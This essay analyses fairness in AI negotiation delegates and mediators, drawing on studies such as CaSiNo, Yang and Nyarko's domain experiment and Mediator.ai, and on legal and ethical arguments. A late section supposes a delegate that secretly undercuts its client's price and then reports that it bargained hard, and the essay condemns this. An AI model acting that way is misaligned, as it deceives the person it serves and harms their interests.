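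Singh measures success with a score called Inequality Discrepancy, the average over all negotiations of

| |*û*₁ − *û*₂| − |*u*₁ − *u*₂| |,

where *û* is a predicted utility and *u* an actual one. On CaSiNo, adding the fairness term cut this score from 3.79 to 2.13, or by 43.8%. The average error in the utilities themselves rose from 2.56 to 2.90. On Deal or No Deal, the score fell by 25.4%, from 1.55 to 1.15, while the utility error rose only slightly, from 2.04 to 2.10.

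The model became better at forecasting inequality but made no deal more equal, because the campers had divided their firewood long before the model processed the transcripts. Singh says that the fairness term is meant to reproduce observed gaps without adding a preference for equality. A reader who saw only the phrase "43.8% reduction in Inequality Discrepancy" could easily think that the deals had become more equal.

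The score also ignores which party is ahead. Suppose the actual utilities are (20, 10) and the model predicts (10, 20). The forecast is off by 10 for each party and puts the wrong party ahead, but its Inequality Discrepancy is zero because the predicted and actual gaps are both 10. The utility loss does penalise this mistake during training, so the model still has some pressure to get the direction right. But readers can't tell from the headline score whether it does, and the rise in utility error on CaSiNo is a reason not to assume so. Keeping the signs would be an easy improvement. The actual difference would then be 10, the predicted difference −10, and the error 20.

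Acting on an accurate forecast could still narrow the gap between the parties, but it could also widen it, depending on who receives the forecast. An adviser might warn the bicycle's buyer that people in the same position usually get only a fifth of the surplus. But a seller's delegate could use the same forecast to learn that this buyer would probably agree to $560, and hold out for that price.

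### When a party misstates its limit

A system needs an estimate of the surplus to split it equally, and outside the laboratory that estimate usually has to be based on what the parties report.

Suppose a neutral sets the bicycle's price halfway between the limits that the parties report. The seller truthfully reports $400. The buyer would pay up to $600 but claims a limit of $520. The neutral sets the price at $460, which splits the reported surplus of $120 equally. The seller gains $60, but the buyer actually gains $140.

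Each dollar that the buyer takes off the reported limit lowers the price by 50 cents, as long as the two reports still overlap. The true gap of $80 is smaller than the $120 gap in the original $560 sale, so the system has made the deal more equal even though the buyer lied. But the lie benefits the buyer and leaves the honest seller $40 worse off than under an equal split, and the system's own records would show a gap of zero.

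If the seller also lies and claims to need $480, the two lies cancel out and the price returns to $500. But if they tell bolder lies, with the buyer claiming a limit of $480 and the seller claiming to need $520, there appears to be no surplus, and the system would end the bargaining without a sale.

The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this rule in 1983, and *Used Car Salesbots?* uses a multi-round version of their game. Suppose each limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $300 and $700, and neither party knows the other's. In the best-known equilibrium, where neither party can expect to do better by changing how much it exaggerates, the bicycle's buyer would claim about $533 and the seller about $467. They would still trade at $500. But parties with a true surplus of less than $100 would fail to reach a deal because of their exaggeration. The rule can therefore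 divide the gains equally when a sale goes ahead, but prevent other sales that would have helped both sides.

One defence against people lying about their limits is not to ask for them. *From Fairness to Efficiency in Repeated Bilateral Trade* (2026) studies a platform that posts prices intended to balance the two sides' gains, and a trade happens only if both sides accept the price. If the platform has learned from earlier sales that $500 is a reasonable price for a bicycle, a one-time buyer can only accept or refuse it, so lying about their limit gains them nothing. But the price can't adapt to the individual. A buyer whose limit was $480 would refuse to pay $500, and if the seller would have accepted $400, a possible surplus of $80 would be lost. A regular customer might also refuse a few acceptable prices in the hope of bringing later ones down.

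Another defence would be to infer the parties' true preferences from their conversation. In *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, Singh tested this by swapping the top two items in the parties' declared preferences in none, half or all of the cases, while leaving the true order in the dialogue. A version of the system that read the dialogue produced slightly more true utility than one that didn't, by 0.008 to 0.015. Singh concludes that the system can use information in the dialogue when it is there. But the advantage was present even when all the declarations were true, and it didn't grow steadily as more of them became false, so this is weak evidence that the system was detecting misstatements. A determined liar would also be much harder to catch, because the buyer who reports a limit of $520 would presumably say the same in conversation.

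### When two agents estimate the surplus differently

Correction can also fail when everyone is honest. Two agents that each insist on an equal share of the surplus may be unable to agree on a price if their estimates of the surplus differ.

In the bicycle sale, each delegate knows its own user's limit and has to guess the other's. Suppose the seller's delegate thinks the buyer would pay up to $660. It calculates an equal-split price of (400 + 660)/2 = $530 and refuses to go lower. The buyer's delegate thinks the seller would accept as little as $360. It calculates an equal-split price of (360 + 600)/2 = $480 and refuses to go higher. Both delegates want an equal split, but their prices are $50 apart, so they make no deal and the $200 surplus is lost.

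The size of the surplus gives no protection. If *B* is the seller's estimate of the buyer's limit and *S* is the buyer's estimate of the seller's, the two can trade only if

400 + *B* ≤ *S* + 600, or *B* − 600 ≤ *S* − 400.

For a sale to happen, the seller must not overestimate the buyer's limit by more than the buyer overestimates the seller's. If the buyer's estimate is exactly right, a one-dollar overestimate by the seller prevents the sale, even if the surplus is thousands of dollars. Since language models have so far been poor at working out the other side's limit, insisting strictly on equality looks impractical for delegates.

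An obvious remedy is to give each delegate some tolerance. If each accepted any price within $25 of the one it considers fair, the bicycle would sell at $505. But a party that knew about the tolerance would have an incentive to ask for $25 more than half. A delegate could instead accept an offer it considers unfair with a probability just low enough to make overcharging unprofitable. The buyer's delegate estimates that an equal split would give each party $120 and that a price of $530 would give the seller $170. If it accepts $530 with a probability slightly below 120/170, or about 71%, the seller can expect slightly less than $120 by the delegate's estimate. The seller would do better to offer what the delegate considers an equal split, but a $530 offer would still succeed about seven times in ten. This policy deters overcharging only if the other side knows about it, and some users would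 object to an agent that turns down a profitable deal by chance.

A fairness aim does not always prevent a trade. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language models bargained over road space on behalf of autonomous and human-driven vehicles, in 135 trials covering 45 traffic situations. Agents with aggressive objectives used the space well when they managed to agree. Fairness-oriented objectives seemed to make agreement easier because both sides made concessions, but some of the road was left unallocated.

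This seems to be the opposite of what happened with the bicycle, perhaps because the agents understood fairness differently. An agent can treat an equal share as the least it will accept or as the most it will ask for. If two agents follow the first rule and their estimates of an equal share differ, they can fail to agree, as the bicycle's delegates did. Agents that follow the second rule will agree easily, but they may leave part of the resource unused if both underestimate their share. When agents bargain over a price, they can split any overlap between their positions, so the second rule is much less wasteful for a bicycle than for a road.

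The wording of the objective may matter as much as its presence. In *Sharing the Road*, some agents also had information about traffic safety, and they could interpret fairness as making room for vehicles that needed more space instead of simply giving way. When only one side had a fairness-oriented objective, the effect depended on which side it was, so the same instruction can change the division differently depending on whose delegate receives it.

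## Can a neutral AI improve a deal without deciding who should gain more?

Two delegates that both want an equal split can lose a sale because they estimate the surplus differently. A neutral AI can avoid this risk by waiting until the parties have made a deal before looking for a better one.

Once the parties have an agreement, a third party asks each of them separately what they care about and drafts a new one, which replaces the first only if both accept it. Raiffa (1985) named this procedure in *Post-settlement settlements*, and the neutral that Yang and Nyarko built for a web-domain sale follows it. Weiss, in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, describes a simpler version in which the two sides ask each other whether they could improve the agreement.

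The procedure seems to separate creating value from dividing it. A neutral AI that only created value could perhaps help both people and leave the division to them.

### Why people may disclose more after the deal

A buyer who needs the bicycle by Friday has good reason to keep quiet about the deadline while the price is still open. Once the buyer and seller have agreed on $560, the seller can't use the deadline to raise the price, because any change needs the buyer's consent. The buyer can now mention the deadline, and the seller can admit to wanting the bicycle out of the hallway. Yang and Nyarko argue that private information loses its value as leverage at this point but can still help create joint gains.

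Their best evidence is a 2020 experiment by Onderstal and Yang on procurement auctions, in which suppliers knew which location the buyer preferred for a project. When that location was also the cheapest for the suppliers, recommending it before the auction would have led them to bid lower and pass the savings to the buyer. A supplier who waited until after winning could keep the savings. Only 42% of bidders recommended the location before the auction, compared with 94% of winners afterwards.

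In the same experiment, the buyer would have paid less if the suppliers had disclosed their information earlier, so the delay benefited the suppliers. Post-settlement settlement encourages people to disclose information by letting them keep whatever they gained from hiding it, which preserves the advantage of whoever bluffed better.

Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that a pessimist could call the procedure a second negotiation with a better fallback, and some studies suggest that better fallbacks don't make people more open. Adding a mediator doesn't by itself give rational parties a reason to be candid either. Yang and Nyarko's reply that disclosure at this stage can at worst do nothing seems too strong. If delivery is worth $30 to the bicycle's buyer and the neutral might add a charge for it, the buyer would do well to say it is worth only $10. The incentive to hide information is smaller than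 before, because it now concerns only the extra value, but it hasn't disappeared. People who expect to deal with each other again have a further reason for caution, since the seller can learn something about the buyer's deadline from a proposal that promises delivery by Thursday.

### Why earlier software achieved little

Researchers built software for this purpose long before language models. Rangaswamy and Shell (1997), in *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations*, presented Negotiation Assistant, a system that helped people put numbers on their preferences. It scored their tentative agreement and suggested packages that would be better for at least one side and worse for neither. According to Yang and Nyarko's review, 14 pairs reached this stage with an inefficient agreement. Six reopened the deal, and three improved it.

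Inspire, a web-based system widely used in negotiation research, did no better. In a 2016 study by Gettinger and colleagues, 163 pairs reached an inefficient agreement in a scenario about bicycle parts. Of these, 52 entered the post-settlement stage and 21 improved their agreement, or about one in eight of the pairs that could have. Most of the pairs that did not improve their agreement, 111 of 142, never entered the stage.

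Part of the trouble was that both systems calculated their suggestions from preferences people had stated before negotiating. Participants in the 1997 study reported that their preferences had since changed, which made the packages unattractive. Inspire didn't let people revise the preferences they had stated. Acting on a suggestion also meant bargaining with the other party again, which some people found unpleasant. Only about half of the pairs that entered Inspire's post-settlement stage exchanged two or more messages there.

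A language model can remove much of this work. After the parties have made a deal, it can ask about their interests in ordinary conversation and write the new contract, which each party then only has to accept or refuse.

### The domain-name experiment

Yang and Nyarko tested this in January 2026 with 344 people in the United States. They adapted a Harvard teaching case in which a geography teacher has bought a web domain by mistake and a small-business owner wants it. Pairs negotiated by text chat and could make binding offers that included a price and any other terms. Each person earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $3 that depended on how good the whole agreement was for them. Both members of a pair could earn a high bonus, but neither got one without a deal.

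The control pairs stopped there. In the treatment pairs, the model interviewed each party for three minutes. It could not read the parties' confidential role instructions, but they could paste in whatever they liked. Each party then saw the old agreement and the model's proposal side by side.

Both parties accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. In nine pairs only one party accepted, and in one pair neither did. The proposals kept the original price in 73 cases and lowered it in the other two. Seventy proposals added details about payment and closing dates, 65 about the transfer of the domain and its fees, and 33 about assurances about the domain or assets that came with it. Only 12 of the 75 first agreements had contained any terms besides price, and those terms mostly restated the price or who would own the domain.

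The interviews covered many more terms than the parties wanted. Public recognition or promotion, such as a credit for the teacher, came up in 109 of 152 interviews, but only 28% of those who took a position on it were in favour. About two-thirds of those who took a position on the transfer date or closing deadline had a clear wish. A neutral that skipped the interviews and inserted a standard list of "win-win" terms could easily have given people things they didn't want.

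Participants then rated their agreement on seven-point scales.

| Statement | Control average | Treatment average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 | 0.74 |
| It feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 | 0.71 |
| I am satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 | 0.64 |
| The other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 | 0.35 |
| The agreement is clear and easy to implement | 6.17 | 6.21 | 0.04 |

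All the differences except the last are statistically significant. The treatment averages also include people whose pair rejected the proposal and so got no new deal. The result for clarity is odd, since most of the new terms were practical details that ought to make a contract easier to carry out. People may have thought that an informal agreement on price was clear enough.

### Does acceptance prove that both parties gained?

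Yang and Nyarko treat the high acceptance rate as evidence that the model routinely found Pareto improvements. The rate is good evidence that people liked the proposals, and it is much better than anything the older software achieved. It is harder to establish whether they gained, because the experiment didn't score the agreements against known values, as laboratory bargaining games do. The participants also didn't transfer any domains, and nobody asked them a month later whether the terms had helped.

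Participants may have accepted for other reasons. They knew that their bonus depended on the whole agreement, including terms other than price, so a longer contract may have looked more likely to pay. The instructions also told them that the AI would look for win-win improvements. The control pairs had no comparable conversation after their negotiation. As Yang and Nyarko point out, some of the increase in satisfaction may come from an interviewer's attention, or from hearing that an offer is good for everyone. A useful comparison would give the control pairs an equally friendly interview, followed by either their original deal or a proposal with terms drawn at random.

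Rasmusen explains in *A Model of Negotiation, Not Bargaining* (1995) that when one side proposes extra terms, the other has to decide how closely to examine them. People who trust a neutral mediator may read its contracts less carefully than they would read an opponent's, which makes their acceptance weaker evidence of what the contract is worth to them. This matters little when a teacher sells an imaginary domain for $2,500, the median price in the experiment, but in a commercial lease, a harmless-looking clause on repairs could cost more than the gain from the rest of the proposal.

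The experiment showed no sign that parties who expect a second stage save their best ideas for it and make a poorer first deal. The treatment pairs, who knew that the AI was coming, included non-price terms in 16% of their first agreements, compared with 10% in the control group. This gives only some reassurance, because people have little reason to plan ahead in a three-minute interview about a stranger's web domain.

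### An unchanged price can still change the gap

The model almost never changed the price, so if the teacher had got an unusually good one, the new agreement usually preserved it. But the model still affected the division, because the new terms also have value, which goes to one or both parties.

Suppose the bicycle's price stays at $560 and a neutral AI adds two terms. The seller will deliver the bicycle, which is worth $30 to the buyer and costs the seller $5 in time and effort. The buyer will pay in cash, which is worth $15 to the seller and costs the buyer nothing. The buyer's gain rises from $40 to $70 and the seller's from $160 to $170, so the gap falls from $120 to $100. Other terms could have widened it. Yang and Nyarko did not measure what each term was worth to each party, so their results don't show whether the added terms narrowed the gap more often than they widened it. People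 rated the new agreements as fairer, but that rating could rise whichever party gained more from the added terms.

The choice is easier to see when the extra value is money. Suppose Carla gains $40 from a deal and Dev gains $20. A neutral AI then finds changes worth another $30, which it can divide between them in any way.

| What the neutral does with the extra $30 | Carla's total gain | Dev's total gain | Utility gap |
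|---|---|---|---|
| Divides it equally | $55 | $35 | $20, Carla ahead |
| Equalises the totals | $45 | $45 | $0 |
| Gives it all to the worse-off party | $40 | $50 | $10, Dev ahead |

Carla and Dev would both gain under the first two proposals. Neither would lose under the third, but Carla would have no particular reason to agree to it. The veto rules out any deal that is worse for one of them than their first deal, but it doesn't rule out any of these three, so the neutral AI has to choose among them.

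The argument for dividing the extra $30 equally is that it exists only if both Carla and Dev agree to the deal. The argument for equal totals is that neither of them found the new money, so neither has a special claim to it, and Carla's lead may have come from something arbitrary, such as her delegate running on a stronger model. An equal division of the extra would leave that lead in place. The third proposal is harder to defend as a way of helping whoever has gained less, because it puts Dev ahead of Carla. It makes more sense if Dev is much poorer than Carla, so that a dollar matters more to him even when he has gained more.

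In bargaining theory terms, the first two proposals use different disagreement points. When gains are measured in money, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all divide the extra equally if the parties start from their first deal. If they start from no deal, all three solutions give each party $45. So a neutral mediator following any of these solutions would still have to decide whether the first deal is a fair starting point.

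A practical argument for starting from the first deal is that the neutral needs less information. To divide the $30 equally, it needs to know only what the new terms are worth. To equalise the totals, it also needs to know what Carla and Dev gained from the original deal, which depends on the limits they hid from each other while bargaining. If Carla falsely claimed to have gained only $20, the same as Dev, the neutral would divide the $30 equally and she would finish with $55 instead of $45. Correcting the first deal therefore restores the incentive to hide information, which post-settlement settlement was meant to remove.

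The neutral also can't shrink the gap by more than the extra value it finds, because neither party may lose. With an extra $10 instead of $30, the most equal proposal that avoids a loss for Carla is $40 for her and $30 for the other party.

Some older negotiation software had an explicit rule about gains. *Computer-based method and apparatus for interactive computer-assisted negotiations*, a patent for a program called ICANS, describes a search for alternatives in which no party loses satisfaction and the largest gain to any party is as small as possible. The purpose was to turn one side's proposal into something that everyone regarded as equivalent, so that they could negotiate from a common base. Using this rule to divide all of Carla and Dev's $30 would give them $15 each. The parties could read such a rule, but when a language model drafts a proposal "for both sides" with no stated rule,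 it still divides the value, and nobody can easily tell on what basis.

### When there is no first deal to fall back on

Mediators in a dispute have a harder job because the parties are angry, disagree about what happened, and may end up with no agreement if the talks fail.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) studied 164 role-played disputes over a basketball jersey, with a human as the seller and GPT-4o as the buyer. The buyer believes the seller sent the wrong jersey, the seller thinks the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies. An AI mediated 55 of the disputes, human novices mediated 50, and 59 had no mediator. In the AI condition, a small version of GPT-5 rated the need to step in after each message, and the full model wrote to the parties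 when the rating was above seven out of ten.

Talks failed in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator. These differences could easily be due to chance. But the AI behaved very differently from the human mediators, who were novices. It suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the humans. In one message, it offered a choice between returning the jersey for a full refund and keeping it for a partial one, with details about postage and reviews. In a typical message, a human mediator told both sides that they would have to compromise.

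This may have helped the parties find more value. When their priorities differed enough to allow trades, pairs with an AI mediator tended to score more points together than pairs with a human one, though the result fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). The same effect was significant for the human sellers' own scores but not for the AI buyer's.

Hale and Gratch also report that the sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI's messages but did not fall significantly after the humans' messages. The measure combines another language model's ratings of anger, fear and sadness. The anger ratings agreed moderately well with people's ratings, but the fear and sadness ratings hardly agreed at all, so it is safer to say only that the AI may have calmed the sellers.

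An earlier study by the same group had looked more promising. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues showed 106 people two suggested interventions at some point in a recorded dispute, one by GPT-4 and one by a human novice. Of these people, 71 preferred GPT-4's and 35 preferred the novice's. In a second experiment, human mediators handled 98 live disputes. The talks failed in 11% of the disputes where the mediator's timing was most like the model's and in 29% of the rest. But calm disputes could explain this difference, because they give little reason to intervene, so the mediator's timing would match the model's and the parties would probably settle anyway. The model also never mediated between live disputants in this study. When Hale and Gratch had a model do so, any advantage in reaching agreement was too small to detect.

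Their buyers may be partly responsible. About one dispute in five fails when two people play this scenario, compared with about half here, which suggests GPT-4o played an unusually stubborn buyer. Professional mediators would also be a much stronger comparison than novices recruited online.

The jersey dispute shows how seeking joint value can affect its division. Each side had 100 points to allocate across the issues. The AI buyer put 57 on getting a refund and 14 on keeping its review up. The average seller put 39 on refusing the refund and 30 on having that review removed. On these two issues, a full refund in exchange for removing the review gives the buyer 57 points and the seller 30. No refund, with the review left up, gives the buyer 14 and the seller 39. A mediator that maximizes the total will recommend the first deal, 87 points against 53, which favours the buyer. Hale and Gratch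 paid their human mediators a bonus that rose with the share of the potential joint gain that the parties achieved. A mediator with that incentive could be impartial between the two people and still push for a utilitarian division.

### Mediator.ai and the Nash product

Mediator.ai, an online service launched in April 2026, chooses its division by an explicit rule. In the launch post, *Show HN*, a developer who goes by sanity traces the idea to a prenuptial agreement. Sanity had hired a mediator and found the meetings useful, but saw no systematic way to get from them to a final agreement. Nash's solution seemed to provide one, but it requires a utility for every possible deal, and even experts struggle to supply those.

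The service gets around this by having a language model interview each party and then compare draft agreements for that party. Sanity found that models are poor at scoring a single draft but good at judging which of two drafts a person would prefer. The software estimates utilities from many such comparisons. A genetic algorithm then alters and recombines the drafts, keeps the ones that score best, and repeats the process, using the Nash product to guide the search for an agreement that both parties are likely to accept.

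This is a clever use of what language models do well, but it relies heavily on the accuracy of the estimates. The Nash product depends on how strongly people prefer one draft to another, which a single comparison doesn't reveal. Software can infer that strength from how consistently the model picks one draft over the other, but a model could consistently pick a draft because of a difference that its user considers trivial. The launch post gives no results from completed mediations that would help show whether the estimates are good enough.

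Commenters on the post worried that people would game the system by pretending to care a great deal about everything. One correctly replied that this wouldn't work because the Nash solution is scale-invariant. Someone could still gain by exaggerating how much they care about some things but not others, or by claiming to have a better alternative than they do.

Another commenter objected that a Nash agreement can look unfair when one side barely cares about the outcome but can veto it. A reply defended the method for this same property, because it reflects the parties' real power instead of treating them as equals. Whether a mediator may accept such an imbalance depends partly on the mediator's duties.

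The service's own example shows how much the starting point matters. Two fictional people, Daniel and Maya, open a bakery as equal partners. Daniel later takes a second job, and Maya asks for 70% of the business. The system proposed 60% for Maya and 40% for Daniel, who could return to half if he recommits. Several commenters took Daniel's side, pointing out that the two had agreed on equal shares and that his second job had been paying the rent on their shared home.

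Under Raiffa's procedure, the original agreement would stand unless both partners preferred the new one, so Daniel could refuse to go below half unless other terms made up for the loss. If Maya would otherwise walk out and the bakery would close, 40% may be a clear gain for him. A mediator can calculate the Nash product from either starting point, but the deal that maximizes it will be different.

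## Should a system narrow the gap, and does it matter whom it serves?

A mediator's starting point can determine how much of a bakery each partner keeps, but the mathematics can't justify choosing one starting point over another. That requires an argument about why uneven gains are a problem. People who favour correction give several such arguments, which support different remedies, and some of these remedies leave the price unchanged.

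### Advantages that nobody earned

Suppose the bicycle's seller gets $560 because their delegate runs on a better model than the buyer's, though the seller was no more patient or persuasive. In Project Deal's mixed markets, chance decided who had the better model, and prices shifted anyway. Having the better model seems a poor reason for one person to gain more than another.

This argument would condemn too much. Some people bargain better because they are quick-witted or have a cousin who used to sell cars, and few of us think they should hand back what they gain from it. Paying for a better model resembles hiring a good lawyer, which doesn't oblige anyone to compensate the other side. Even if the seller has no special claim to the extra money, it doesn't follow that the buyer has one.

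A narrower version of the argument still holds. If the price would have been $540 with equal models, only $20 of the gap comes from the difference in models. Removing that part would still leave the seller $80 ahead, and closing the rest would require a different argument. The narrower version also supports giving both sides equally good delegates and leaving prices alone. In *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, Kern (2026) interviews Zach Shefska, whose company CarEdge sells AI help to car buyers. Shefska points out that a dealership negotiates every day while most buyers negotiate only occasionally, so a buyer's own agent can help close the gap in experience. Shefska has a commercial interest, but the point about experience is hard to dispute.

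However, better agents may not reach the people who need them. Michelle Vaccaro, who ran the MIT competition, told the *Financial Times* that capable models could give negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative. But Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, reports Vaccaro saying that differences in bargaining power could grow instead if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

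### Losses that nobody notices

People usually defend an uneven deal by saying that both sides agreed to it. That defence is weaker if one side could not have known it was at a disadvantage, as seems to have happened to people with the weaker model in Project Deal.

Something similar happens in ordinary shopping. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon et al., 2026) describes a test in which 437 volunteers bought the same groceries through Instacart, a delivery service. At one supermarket in Washington, the same dozen eggs had four different prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. According to Instacart, the differences came from limited tests that assigned prices at random and used no personal data. A shopper who paid $4.79 agreed to that price without knowing that someone else was paying 80 cents less.

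Still, hidden information is normal in bargaining. The bicycle's buyer never learns the lowest price the seller would accept, and we don't usually take that to mean the buyer didn't agree to $560. The buyer knew what they were buying, what it was worth to them, and that the seller wanted a high price.

But not knowing the other side's limit, which everyone who haggles expects, differs from not knowing that your own delegate usually gets worse prices than the other side's. Disclosure is the natural remedy for the second problem. If a marketplace told the buyer that their delegate typically pays 4% more than a better one, and the buyer went ahead anyway, they would have given informed consent to the $560 price, even though the gap would still be $120. So this argument supports telling people about their disadvantage, and it supports equal gains only if telling them is impossible.

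Disclosure has to come early when a delegate closes deals by itself. In August 2026, an American appeals court considered whether Perplexity's shopping agent could enter Amazon's store. The court reasoned that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers", because the agent acts only when its user tells it to. The ruling concerned access to a website, and left open whether courts will treat the prices an agent accepts the same way. If they do, users could be treated as having agreed to bargains they never saw.

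### Small losses that add up

Losses of a few dollars, like the one on the bicycle, add up if the same person bears them on every purchase. Suppose someone's delegate makes 100 purchases a year, and each price is $5 away from an equal split. If the direction is random, the gains and losses mostly cancel out, and the person typically finishes the year about 5 × √100 = $50 ahead or behind. If a weaker model puts them on the losing side every time, they lose $500.

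Platform work may offer a real case. Manchon and co-authors cite Oxford research on more than 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, its share of fares rose from around 25% to 29%, or about 80 pence more on a £20 fare. Drivers' hourly earnings, before costs and adjusted for inflation, fell from over £22 to just over £19. Uber said it did not recognise the figures. The before-and-after comparison also can't prove that the algorithm caused the whole fall, since other conditions may have changed.

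Random differences between deals mostly cancel out over many deals, so it makes more sense to correct a consistent bias than to equalise each deal. Nobody can find such a bias by looking at their own purchases, since one $560 bicycle looks much like another. That is a good reason for someone with records of many deals to check the averages, by model and by type of user.

### Offers that people refuse

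A strong bargainer may also have a selfish reason to share. Since the early 1980s, economists have run an experiment called the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. Many people reject small shares, so a proposer who offers too little risks getting nothing.

A delegate can take the risk of refusal into account without caring about fairness. Suppose the buyer would certainly accept $500 for the bicycle but might refuse $560. Asking for $560 gives the seller an expected gain of $160 × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance of refusal. This is less than the certain $100 gain from asking for $500 if *q* exceeds 37.5%.

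The argument's weakness is that people can refuse an offer for being lopsided only if they can tell that it is. Both players in an ultimatum game usually know the size of the sum, but the bicycle's buyer sees only a price of $560 and a seller who won't go lower. A seller with a good enough delegate might therefore keep 80% of the surplus without offending the buyer.

Hidden gaps are sometimes discovered. Instacart, for example, ended its price tests within two weeks of the report on them. So a delegate whose client will meet the same people again, or who depends on a good reputation, has some reason to take less than it could, even while the gap is hidden. This argument gives little reason to share in a single sale between strangers.

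### Should taxes do this instead?

Someone who accepts that the buyer should end up with more money might still think a bicycle sale is the wrong place to arrange it. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell give a well-known argument for leaving redistribution to taxes in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994).

Suppose an income tax takes 30 cents of each extra dollar that high earners make, and a legal rule that favours poorer people effectively takes another cent. High earners then have the same incentive to work as they would under a 31% tax. But the legal rule also distorts the behaviour it governs. If rich drivers pay higher damages than poor ones for identical accidents, some drivers will take too much care and others too little. A neutral rule with a 31% tax would give poorer people the same money without this distortion, and the resulting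 gain could make everyone better off.

This is a strong objection to a system that tries to correct differences in wealth one purchase at a time. If delegates charged richer people more for bicycles, those people would have slightly less reason to earn, and some would buy fewer bicycles or send a poorer friend to bargain. Delegates would also have to guess who was rich, and a poor person who didn't want a bicycle would get nothing.

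Equalising the gains from a deal is a different aim, though. If the seller is poor and the buyer is rich, moving the price from $560 to $500 takes $60 from the poorer person. Kaplow and Shavell's argument concerns redistribution by income, while a weaker model can put rich and poor alike at a disadvantage. An income tax can't correct that, because two people with the same income pay the same tax whichever delegate they use. Chris Sanchirico made a related criticism in 2000, that legal rules can promote equity when they respond to differences that income doesn't reveal. Kaplow and Shavell replied that this gives no general reason for legal rules to favour the poor. They seem right on that narrower point, but it doesn't weaken the case for correcting an advantage that comes from a better model.

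### What equal gains can cost

Moving the bicycle's price from $560 to $500 leaves the surplus at $200. The losses come from how people act when they expect the correction.

Suppose the seller could spend $60 on repairs that would make the bicycle worth $100 more to the buyer, without changing what it is worth to the seller. If the seller expects to keep 80% of the surplus, the repairs bring her $80, so she makes them. If a system will divide the surplus equally, they bring her only $50, so she doesn't, and the two parties together miss out on a net gain of $40.

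One fix is to repay the seller's $60 before dividing the rest, though someone would have to check that the seller spent it. A buyer who could add value by researching the right bicycle likewise has little reason to do so if the seller will take 80% of the benefit. Equal shares give both sides some reason to make an effort, so whether equal division lowers the total depends on whose effort matters more.

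Narrowing the gap is harder when the parties can't exchange money. For Ada and Ben's workshop, the egalitarian deal produces 102.9 points in total, compared with 120 under the utilitarian deal, a loss of 17.1 points if their points are comparable. If Ada could compensate Ben through the rent, they could choose the most productive arrangement and avoid much of that loss. So where money is available, a system meant to make gains more equal should adjust the price and leave efficient terms unchanged.

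### Fair conduct and equal gains

Many people who think a bargainer has duties to the other side mean limits on how it bargains. A delegate shouldn't invent a rival buyer or hide that the brakes fail. These limits apply however the gains are divided, so a seller who bargains honestly and gets $560 has broken none of them.

A ban on exploiting vulnerable people is closer to a rule about outcomes. In a 1903 English case, two ships were in danger in a harbour and the master of a tug demanded "£1,000 or no rope". The court refused to enforce the promise to pay and allowed £200. It based that sum on what the tug's help was reasonably worth, and did not try to give the tug and the ship equal gains.

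The two approaches can even conflict. Suppose the seller would sell the bicycle to anyone for $540, but a buyer reveals that they will lose their job unless they have a bicycle by Monday, and that they would pay up to $900. A rule against exploiting need would keep the price at $540, where the buyer gains $360 and the seller $140. A rule that equalised dollar gains would raise the price to $650, so that each gained $250, and the buyer would pay $110 more because they were desperate. A delegate that protects vulnerable people therefore needs a limit on how it uses their need, and a target of equal dollar gains can't replace that limit.

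### A delegate has a client

When a seller's delegate quietly lowers the price from $560 to $500, the person it is supposed to represent loses $60. A human agent who did this would breach a basic duty under American agency law, which requires agents to act loyally for their principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. Lawyers can advise a client to be generous, but the client decides whether to settle.

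Anthropic takes a similar position in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Claude acts for its principals, but it should also care about the wellbeing of other people in a conversation. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party, but "without representing their interests". If Claude negotiates for a seller, then, it should not lie to the buyer or bargain on the buyer's behalf.

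The document, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, also rules out secretly doing a worse job. If Claude declines all or part of a task, it should make that clear instead of implying that its work is the best it can do. A delegate that considered $560 unfair could tell the seller that it would not ask for more than $500, and the seller could look for another delegate. It could not ask for only $500 and then report that it had bargained hard.

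Anthropic holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than the American Bar Association's model rules set for lawyers. Those rules forbid false statements of material fact to other people, but under an official comment, claims about what a client would accept in a settlement ordinarily don't count as such statements. So a lawyer could say that the seller won't take less than $550. Claude may keep the $400 to itself, but it could not make that claim, because it should basically never lie to or deceive anyone it deals with. An honest delegate may earn its client less than a bluffing one. Limits on the tactics a delegate may use can also cost the client money, though a client who knows about them in advance can plan around them.

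It isn't always obvious who the client is. Suppose a bicycle shop uses Claude to haggle with customers on its website. In the constitution's terms, the shop is an "operator", which builds a service on Claude, and the customer is a "user". Both are principals, so the sentence about not representing the other party doesn't clearly apply to the customer. Anthropic gives operators more trust than users, but it also gives users some protections that operators can't remove. It seems reasonable to let the shop's system seek a good price, provided customers know that it works for the shop.

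OpenAI's approach also begins with the person giving instructions. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, reorganises the company's guidance around five values, led by faithfulness to human intent. Another value, care, covers the circumstances of people affected by a model's work and relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). For a negotiating delegate, care would plausibly include the ordinary rules against cheating a customer. It is much harder to read as a duty to equalise gains, since few trades have such a norm.

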